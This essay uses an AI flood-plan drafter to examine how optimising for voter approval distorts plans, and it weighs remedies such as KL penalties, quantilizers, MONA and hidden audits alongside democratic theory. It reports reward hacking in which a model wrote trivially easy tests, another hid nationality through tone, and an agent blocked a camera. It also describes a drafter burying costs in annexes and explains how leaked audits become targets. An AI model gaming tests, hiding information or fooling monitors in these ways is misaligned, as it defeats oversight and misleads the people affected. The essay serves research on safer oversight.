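A city can use approval as a training goal, a selection rule or a final test. If approval is the training goal, the drafter learns to get better at winning votes. If it is a selection rule, the drafter doesn't change, but it writes many plans and the city submits the one residents seem most likely to approve. If it is a final test, approval only determines whether a finished plan becomes law.

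*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post about testing AI systems for harmful aims, gives a calculation that also applies to flood plans. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans are good, and residents approve 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. If planners use approval only as a final test, 9 good plans and 9 bad ones pass, so an approved plan has a 50 per cent chance of being good.

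Suppose that a small change, such as moving the borrowing to an annex, can get any bad plan approved without making it better. A drafter trained on approval will probably learn to make that change. Nearly every plan then passes, and an approved plan has only about a 10 per cent chance of being good. The post describes the 10 per cent figure as a guess about how training would go, whereas the 50 per cent figure follows from the arithmetic.

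The effect of a selection rule depends on how many drafts the city tries. With a single attempt, the city has a 9 per cent chance of a good new law and a 9 per cent chance of a bad one. If the drafter submits unrelated plans one at a time until residents approve one, a plan always passes eventually, so each chance rises to 50 per cent. An approved plan is as likely to be good as bad in both cases. If the city instead picks the draft with the highest predicted vote from thousands, it also favours plans whose appeal the prediction exaggerates.

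Approval works best as a final test when the drafter and the residents make different mistakes. A drafter that minimises predicted flood damage might put noisy pumps under people's bedrooms, because the damage model ignores noise. Residents will probably notice, since nothing in the drafter's training taught it to hide the pumps. Training the drafter on approval instead would remove the faults that residents notice and leave the others.

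The test still has to distinguish good plans from bad ones fairly well. If 1 per cent of plans are good and residents are only twice as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one, an approved plan has about a 2 per cent chance of being good. Trying another drafter won't help if every drafter relies on the same faulty flood model.

A drafter trained without approval data may never learn what residents want, and it will then keep losing votes on sound plans. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others are more useful when held back for testing. A city could therefore train the drafter on a survey of residents' priorities and use their verdicts on its plans only as a final test.

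### What a veto still lets through

A drafter with an aim other than approval can pursue it as far as the veto allows. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model an official who wants to spend as much as possible and makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Such officials needn't be selfish. A school superintendent may sincerely think schools need more money, and a drafter that minimises flood damage would similarly favour an ever higher wall.

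Suppose residents want to spend 100 on flood protection, and the city will spend 60 if they reject the plan. If they dislike overspending as much as underspending, they will accept anything up to 140, because 140 is as far from 100 as 60 is. (In the model, people vote yes when they are indifferent.) The drafter can therefore get 40 more than residents want, even though they all understand the plan and vote in their own interests.

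Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know exactly what they are voting on. If residents underestimate the spending by 20, a plan that costs 160 looks like 140 and passes. It is 60 away from what they want, while rejection would have left them 40 away.

| Spending if residents reject the plan | Most that can pass | Most that can pass if residents underestimate it by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 220 |
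| 60 | 140 | 160 |
| 90 | 110 | 130 |

A veto protects people only against losses they perceive. It guarantees that residents end up no worse off than if they had rejected the plan, provided they see the true cost. When they don't, every figure in the last column is worse for them than rejection.

The table also shows that a worse fallback lets the drafter spend more. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, even if they would all prefer something cheaper. Voters can therefore be better off when an official may spend a moderate amount without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then leaves them with something tolerable. A sunset clause could have the opposite effect if rejecting renewal would leave the city with no flood protection.

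A city could limit the drafter's power by setting a fallback of 90, but it would then spend 90 even on a project that residents, on reflection, would rather scrap.

The drafter also has to know residents' limit, as the official in the model does. Otherwise it might propose 170 and lose. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extend the model to uncertain turnout and to officials who exploit a sequence of elections. With several attempts, a drafter could start at 170 and lower the figure until a plan passed.

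### How a test turns back into a goal

A drafter that learns from each rejection starts treating approval as its goal. After losing with 170, it might cut the plan to 140 or move 30 into an annex that few people read, and either version would pass. The city could avoid this by restarting the drafter with no record of earlier votes, but the drafter would repeat mistakes that residents had rightly rejected. Votes are also public, so they may end up in a later model's training data.

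Developers can still select for approval without training on it. Suppose a company tries 20 sets of instructions for its drafter and sells the version whose plans do best in trial votes. This is again a selection rule, but applied to drafters instead of plans. According to the forum post, developers routinely use test results to decide what to try next, but this causes much less trouble than training on the test directly.

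A government can produce the same effect by replacing any drafter whose plan fails. Suppose half of the available drafters write candid plans, which pass 60 per cent of the time, and half write evasive ones, which pass 80 per cent of the time. A candid drafter lasts for 2.5 plans on average and an evasive one for 5. Evasive drafters therefore write two-thirds of the plans and about 73 per cent of those that pass, even if no drafter learns anything.

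### Keeping the drafter close to its starting point

If some approval gets into training anyway, the city can limit how much the training changes the drafter. The usual method is a KL penalty. Training then maximises average approval minus β × KL, where β sets the size of the penalty and KL measures how far the drafter has moved from its original version:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the chance that the trained drafter writes plan x, Q(x) is the chance that the original drafter writes it, and the sum covers all possible plans.

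Whether the penalty helps depends on residents' errors. Suppose again that benefit and error are independent and both standard normal. Training can add at most the square root of the KL divergence to average benefit, so a KL of 1 adds up to 1 point and a KL of 4 adds up to 2. If a KL of 4 would have been safe, a city that limited the drafter to 1 would lose half the possible gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that their reassuring result for light-tailed, independent errors also holds under a KL penalty, so benefit can keep rising as the penalty weakens.

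With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may fail altogether. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, as in the earlier example. A drafter could write 9,999 of every 10,000 plans as before and make the remaining one score above a million. That would raise average approval by about 150 with a KL divergence of only 0.003 and almost no change in benefit. With normal errors, the same rise would require a KL divergence of more than 5,000.

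Kwa and colleagues don't think training would necessarily find such a strategy. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents it, so a city could base the drafter's reward only on whether each plan passes or fails. The limit has to apply to each plan's score, though. If the city capped only the reward for a high average, a few absurd scores could still make up for thousands of ordinary plans.

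Another weakness, which doesn't depend on heavy tails, is that this kind of distance has no direct connection to danger, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues observe in *MONA* (2025). If the original drafter sets the compensation cutoff at 10 centimetres instead of 30 in one plan out of 20, always choosing 10 adds only about 3 to the KL divergence. Choosing the friendlier of two equally likely wordings in each of 300 sentences adds about 208. A penalty strict enough to stop the cutoff change would also prevent many harmless improvements.

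### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the search differently. It takes plans from a trusted baseline, such as those competent human planners would write, and ranks them by predicted approval. A 10 per cent quantilizer then picks one at random from the top tenth.

Suppose one baseline plan in 1,000 contains a contract that would cost the city 500 million, so the expected loss from a baseline plan is 0.5 million. At worst, all the plans with this contract are in the top tenth and make up 1 per cent of it. The quantilizer's expected loss is then 5 million, while a drafter that always picked the most popular plan could cost the city the full 500 million.

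The same reasoning works for any harm, even one nobody has identified in advance, because a 10 per cent quantilizer makes no plan more than 10 times as likely. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a 10 per cent quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the baseline's, and a 1 per cent quantilizer's is at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score.

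*Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, includes a comment that sampling several options and taking the best is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. If trusted planners write ten plans and the city submits the most popular one, the chance of getting the ruinous contract is again at most ten times the baseline chance.

In the normal example, the best of 100 drafts delivered about 1.8 points of benefit. A 10 per cent quantilizer would deliver about 1.2, roughly 30 per cent less, and the best of ten drafts would deliver about 1.1, nearly 40 per cent less.

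The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If each plan has a 1 per cent chance of containing the ruinous contract, a drafter that writes 100 plans a year has up to a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one, compared with about 10 per cent for the baseline planners. A city may also have only 30 comparable past plans, so the top tenth would contain only three.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half the baseline plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The baseline's hidden effects average zero, but a quantilizer could choose only from the harmful half. A city that knows only that the baseline has done reasonably well overall can't rule this out.

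Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations, each of which rewarded an agent for something other than what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned a reward for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this reward leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three simulations. However, they clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human demonstrations only with the robot, and only at the strictest setting, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. A city might therefore do just as well by asking its drafter to imitate good planners.

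### Rewarding one step at a time

Suppose a drafter first designs the impact assessment and then writes the plan to be assessed. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step for approval that comes after the second, so the drafter can learn to design an assessment that its plan will pass, for example by choosing a simulated flood that its embankment will survive.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose removing that credit with a method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step earns only its own reward. Part of that reward is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, which makes the approval non-myopic. Engineers would rate the assessment on its merits, and the later vote on the plan wouldn't affect that rating.

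In one experiment with MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA-trained version earned lower rewards and wrote better programs, although both versions received the same feedback at each step.

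In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone, such as by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

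The last experiment used a much simpler agent, which had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera with one block so it could score with both, but an agent that optimised one step at a time didn't.

MONA doesn't stop a drafter from misleading people in a single step, such as in a summary, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't prevent sycophancy. It also fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. When they based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality came back.

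This conflicts with the simulated hindsight that helped in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. In discussing that work, Farquhar and colleagues argue that forecasts, combined with other remedies for sycophancy, will be safer for future systems more capable than people. Hindsight may help more with a single flood plan, where the immediate danger is a misleading summary. MONA looks more useful when the drafter also designs assessments.

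The drawback of MONA is that the drafter learns only strategies that its overseers can understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and a MONA-trained system would probably never have learned it. Similarly, a drafter might discover that buying a quarry upstream was the cheapest way to protect the city, but it would get no credit until an engineer understood why. Nothing would be lost if forecasts were perfect, so how much is lost depends on how far the drafter's ability exceeds its overseers'. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need MONA.

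### An audit that the drafter never sees

These limits don't show whether the city's approved plans are any good. To find out, the city could give a separate panel several weeks, independent engineers and its own flood simulations to review a random sample of them. The panel would report to the council, and neither the drafter nor its developer would learn the verdicts.

A panel like this could detect a growing gap between approval and quality. Suppose residents keep approving 80 per cent of plans, but the share of approved plans that the panel endorses falls from 80 to 55 per cent in a year. The city could not detect this drop from residents' votes alone. With 20 audits a year, it would have less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant drop. With 50, it would have about a four in five chance. If each audit took as much of people's time as one of Oregon's citizen panels,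 50 audits would take 6,000 person-days.

The city should also ask the panel whether the plan will benefit residents, rather than whether it will pass. Farquhar and colleagues warn that participants in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and simply forecast a high reward. Experts who forecast whether a plan will pass could likewise account for its hidden costs without reporting them. Even when asked about benefits, the experts can't observe a flood that hasn't happened, and they may share the drafter's mistakes about rainfall.

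The city could go further and give the panel a veto. In the first example, 9 good plans and 9 bad ones passed citizen review. If the panel is as accurate as residents and its mistakes are independent of theirs, it would pass about 8 of the good plans and 1 of the bad ones, so a plan that passes both tests has a 90 per cent chance of being good. The veto would also block about one in ten of the good plans that residents had approved. As with the citizen panels, the city would need evidence that this panel works.

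A city that acts on audits is selecting for drafters that pass them, but this selection is fairly weak. Suppose one drafter in 1,000 happens to write bad plans that fool the panel. If the city tries up to ten unrelated drafters and keeps the first that passes its audit, the chance of ending up with such a drafter is at most 1 per cent. No comparable limit applies if a developer trains on thousands of audit verdicts.

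Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. Their loan experiment only partly supports this comparison, because the model hid nationality even when they accidentally rewarded mentions of it. The model probably avoided the subject from the start, so it may have learned very little from the monitor.

Audits can also become a target when information about them leaks. A developer could hire former panel members, or train a model on published reports to predict what the panel will say. Keeping the reports secret would prevent some of this, but residents would then go on repaying a loan for an embankment without knowing that the panel considers it unsafe. The city could publish findings about dangerous plans and have different experts run the next audits with new tests, though those audits would cost more and be harder to compare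 with earlier ones.

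## Is approval only a proxy, or part of what makes a policy good?

Suppose an audit panel tells the council that residents have approved a poor flood plan. A resident could object that the panel has no authority to grade their vote. Calling approval a proxy assumes that the plan has some real value to the public, which experts could in principle work out without asking whether anyone accepts it. But the plan trades a park against lower taxes, and one street's safety against another's view. The resident might say that such questions have no right answer independent of the vote, because the city decides what a park is worth by voting.

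Marmor, in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, describes how deliberation could matter either because it constitutes the common good or because it helps people discover truths about it. Goodhart's law applies most naturally to the second case, because approval is then a proxy for something separate. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the will of a people has no form independent of the procedures that represent it, such as polls and elections. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the definition of "public interest" is itself political, so whoever defines it for the drafter is taking a political position.

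Under a weaker version of the objection, some plans are better than others whatever residents think, but residents' approval still gives the city the right to carry out a plan, even a mediocre one.

### Votes as a tool

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, rejects the idea that a vote has this kind of authority in itself. He considers a political system a tool, and thinks people should choose the one with the best consequences, judged impartially. He imagines five people who have to climb down a mountain roped together. Three are experienced, and the other two ask for an equal say because the decisions affect everyone equally. Arneson sides with the three, even if a mistake would mean only broken bones or an extra night in the cold. In his view, nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their involvement makes the decision worse and imposes serious, avoidable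 burdens on others.

On this view, a Goodhart failure is as serious as it first appeared, because a vote that no longer tracks public benefit no longer serves its main purpose. But Arneson's test is comparative, so a flawed vote is still worth keeping if an unchecked drafter would do worse. Votes can also improve policy by giving politicians a reason to care about citizens' interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Amartya Sen's claim that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. If Sen is right, competing for approval has sometimes helped prevent famine.

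The climbers also face an easier problem than the residents. They all want to get down safely, and three of them have a record of doing so. Residents disagree about what they want, and no AI drafter has a record of writing flood plans that last thirty years.

### An equal say

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) starts from that disagreement about justice and the common good, and from people's interest in having others respect their judgement. Christiano concludes that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, and that giving each an equal say does this. A decision made this way has a kind of justice that the same decision by a court could not have.

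He thinks this value is intrinsic but conditional. Pleasure may be similar, since people usually consider it good in itself but may see no value in a sadist's pleasure. A democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates equality, for instance by barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. But these limits cover only democratic and liberal rights and an economic minimum, so a wasteful embankment wouldn't cross them.

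Christiano's limits concern what a decision does, but his reasoning seems to extend to how a drafter gets it approved. If the drafter chooses what everyone reads and can get almost any plan approved, residents have hardly any say even though their votes are equal. Equality alone might not rule this out. Arneson discusses a related view, held by Niko Kolodny, that people can have equal influence even if none of them has any, as long as no citizen controls the result. A drafter that fooled everyone equally might meet that condition, at least if nobody controlled the drafter.

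David Estlund takes a mixed position in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He observes that a coin toss is also fair, so fairness alone can't explain why anyone should obey the result of a vote. He thinks a vote has authority partly because democratic procedures tend to do better than chance, and partly because people with very different outlooks can reasonably accept them. These people couldn't all accept rule by experts, since they would disagree about who the experts are.

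Residents would then have to put up with an occasional bad plan. But if a drafter misled them so well that the majority was usually wrong, citizen review would do worse than a coin toss and lose its authority. So a Goodhart failure is still possible on Estlund's view, though only a pattern of bad approvals would show one.

### The power to say no

Philip Pettit values a veto because it protects people from domination, which means living under someone else's power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Arneson illustrates the idea with a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop people from crossing but is firmly disposed not to. On Pettit's account, the people who cross still aren't free, because they depend on the troll's good will to do so.

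If a drafter's plans automatically became law, residents would be in the same position, however good the plans were. A veto gives them some protection, even if they use it to vote down a sound embankment. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, defines democracy by the goal of empowering ordinary people, and a mistaken rejection is still an exercise of power.

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), however, Pettit rejects government by mass yes-or-no votes as infeasible and hostile to deliberation. Residents who approve an embankment because it is named after a dead footballer also aren't giving government the shared reasons he wants it to follow.

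If the drafter can hide the costs of almost any plan, residents still depend on it to be honest, even if they have a veto. A Goodhart failure would then be a form of domination, probably by whoever controls the drafter.

Arneson replies that stopping actual abuse is more urgent than removing unused power. He argues that if only an undemocratic state could stop private bullying, then minimising domination would favour that state. An unchecked flood-plan drafter seems unlikely to prevent any comparable abuse.

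### What consent to surgery requires

Consent to surgery shows how approval can be more than a proxy and still be open to a Goodhart failure. A patient's signature is fairly weak evidence that an operation will do her good, since the surgeon usually knows more about that than she does. Its main purpose is to give him permission to operate. If he hides a serious risk of paralysis to get her signature, he doesn't really have her permission, even if the operation goes perfectly. A surgeon who optimises for signatures can therefore end up with signatures that don't give him permission.

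Informed consent doesn't require the patient to understand everything. A 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling requires doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. By that standard, the drafter would have to tell residents about the thirty years of borrowing but not about the grade of concrete. The drafter could still argue for its plan, as a surgeon can recommend an operation.

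Suppose the drafter conceals the borrowing to win approval for an excellent embankment. On Arneson's view, the vote has produced a good result, though the city should trust the next vote less. On the other views, something has already gone wrong, because residents never agreed to the plan the city is carrying out.

The case is harder to judge if nobody lies. A drafter can end up burying faults in annexes simply because plans with buried faults pass more often. A patient's consent is probably still valid if the surgeon didn't know about a risk. The city has less of an excuse, since it chose to reward approval and could have foreseen the result, as could a hospital that promoted surgeons for collecting signatures.

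The comparison has limits. A patient who refuses surgery doesn't have it, but a resident who votes against the embankment still has to pay for it if it is approved. And if rejection takes a majority of all residents, not voting counts as approval, whereas hospitals don't treat silence as consent to a routine operation. Approval at citizen review therefore can't count as consent from the people who lose the vote. They need another reason to accept the result, such as Christiano's, that they had an equal say.

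### When residents and experts want different things

The resident's objection is strongest when people understand a plan and want it even though experts think it is worse. Suppose engineers recommend a high wall with a 6 per cent chance of being overtopped in thirty years. Residents prefer a lower wall with a 26 per cent chance, because the high one would hide the river. They have seen both figures and a picture of each wall. The engineers are right about the flood risk, but they have no special knowledge of how much the view is worth. The residents' approval of the lower wall settles that question, so it isn't a failed measurement here.

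Most plans mix questions like this with factual ones. A vote can decide whether the view is worth the extra risk, but not whether the 26 per cent figure is correct.

The political theorist Laura Valentini draws a related distinction between thin and deep reasonable disagreement about justice. She values democracy only for its results, if at all, when disagreement is thin, but argues that justice itself requires democracy when disagreement is deep, as she thinks it usually is in real politics. Disagreement over how to compensate the forty households that lose out under the flood plan may well be deep in this sense, while disagreement over how fast the pumps will wear out isn't about justice.

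### Explaining away the wrong result

The Goodhart argument is also easy to abuse. Every summary needs some wording, and wording can shift votes, so an expert who dislikes a narrow approval can always say the drafter manipulated people. If residents reject a plan he likes, he can say they didn't understand it. Because experts can make such objections to any result they dislike, the objections alone are no reason to distrust a particular vote.

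This looks like paternalism, which means overruling people for their own good. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, which is about AI in medicine, rejects paternalism because the people affected are the ones entitled to present their interests. Arneson denies that rule by the competent has to be paternalistic. The experienced climbers overrule the others because a mistake would endanger everyone on the rope, and a resident who votes against the pumps may likewise flood his neighbours. This is a good reply when a majority would harm a minority, but a much weaker one when experts overrule nearly everyone to protect those same people. Estlund adds that being right about a policy doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

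Critics of a vote should at least name a fact that residents lacked and show that it would probably have changed the result. They should apply the same test to votes they like.

### What residents would accept if they knew more

One way to run that test is to ask what residents would accept after seeing the results. They could then spot false promises, but luck would also affect their judgement. If a flood big enough to test the embankment comes once in fifty years on average, there is about a 55 per cent chance that none will come in thirty years. Residents may then regret the expense, although the embankment was sensible insurance. They may also get used to whatever the city builds. If they accept a high wall after ten years because they have forgotten the view, it isn't obvious that the wall was the right choice.

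The city could instead ask what residents would accept if they had full information. Nobody has ever had full information about a flood plan, so someone has to guess what fully informed residents would think, and experts making that guess will probably assume those residents would share their views.

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, replace some of this guesswork with evidence. A representative sample of people give their opinions, learn about an issue, discuss it in small groups and give their opinions again. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, cites Fishkin's work as showing that about 70 per cent of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. Revel and Pénigaud point out that such a poll shows the will of a hypothetical public that is better informed than the real one. The participants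 also choose from options that someone else set.

A city could use the poll only to trigger a second vote, which would avoid overruling the real public. Suppose 58 per cent of residents approve the plan, but only 41 per cent of a random sample of 400 support it after reading about the borrowing. The 17-point gap is larger than the sample's margin of error of about 5 points, so the missing information probably matters. The city should then tell everyone about the borrowing and ask again. Supporters and opponents should both choose facts for the sample to read, or the poll will become another way to frame the plan.

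The rule would have to cover rejections as well as approvals. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in a second referendum in 2009. Critics complained that the government would never have held another vote if the first had gone its way.

### Is agreement the point of deliberation?

Even a well-informed vote may leave out something important if a decision gets its value from the discussion behind it. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* attributes a strong form of this view to Jürgen Habermas. On this reading, discussion among people who are honest and willing to change their minds makes an answer right, rather than helping them find one that was already right.

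Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* considers this issue in the case of the Habermas Machine, which searches for statements that a group will endorse. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argues that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal people steer a discussion towards. A system that aims directly for consensus may therefore skip the part of deliberation that mattered.

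According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), high endorsement could mean either that participants reasoned their way to common ground or that the machine found a framing acceptable enough to everyone. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, though the paper doesn't claim that their results are wrong. Palomo Hernández also objects that participants only write and rate opinions, alone and in private.

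Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are proposals that participants can criticise, refine, and approve or reject. They don't intend the machine to make binding policy on its own. People might also accept an outcome they don't fully agree with because the process was fair. This defence is reasonable for the Habermas Machine, but it applies much less to the flood drafter, because the drafter's plans become law and residents can't refine them.

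Better measurement might help with both. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for benchmarks that measure perspective-taking and the coherence of people's preferences as well as consensus. After the review, a city could ask residents to give the best argument for the other side. But if the city rewarded the drafter for good answers, the drafter might just supply a sentence for everyone to repeat.

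### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. In their view, democracy has to let people with conflicting interests live together, so the losers need a reason to accept defeat. A majority vote gives them one because anyone can see how it works. When a language model turns many opinions into one recommendation, nobody can inspect the process, someone may have tampered with it, and a second run may give a different answer.

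Lazar and Manuali also doubt that approval shows much about AI-written proposals, which may be "simply vague enough to obscure disagreement". In one experiment they discuss, 84 per cent of participants said that a generated statement captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. They suspect that people would be choosier if more were at stake. Participants in such experiments have little personal stake in the outcome, unlike residents who will have to pay for an embankment.

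Citizen review avoids part of this criticism, because residents make the final decision by an ordinary vote and anyone can check the count. But residents still can't see why they are voting on this plan and not another. Human drafting can be opaque too, as when officials write a plan after private meetings with developers, but residents can question those officials and vote out the politicians the officials work for. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that people can hold human summarisers of public comments to account, and that the biases of different summarisers tend to cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same bias across a vast number of cases.

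They do see a benefit in vetoes, which push people to look for compromises that nobody will block. But a drafter might instead hide the objectionable part of a policy.

Zaghouani proposes to address the opacity by tracing each clause of an AI-written statement back to the contributions behind it. Participants could normally challenge up to three clauses in each round, and nothing would pass unless people ratified it. The proposal still needs testing, but it would give residents considerably more power than a single vote on a finished plan.

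Better models may not settle the question either. Lazar and Manuali think that developers can probably overcome the faults in AI summaries, but they doubt that neural networks will ever be transparent enough to reconcile competing interests. They would rather use language models in the informal debate around decisions, for example to help people find information or understand a text in another language. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion to guide discussion, but warn against making them binding. Under either proposal, an AI system could still explain the flood plan to residents or point out its faults, but elected councillors would have to answer for the plan's contents.
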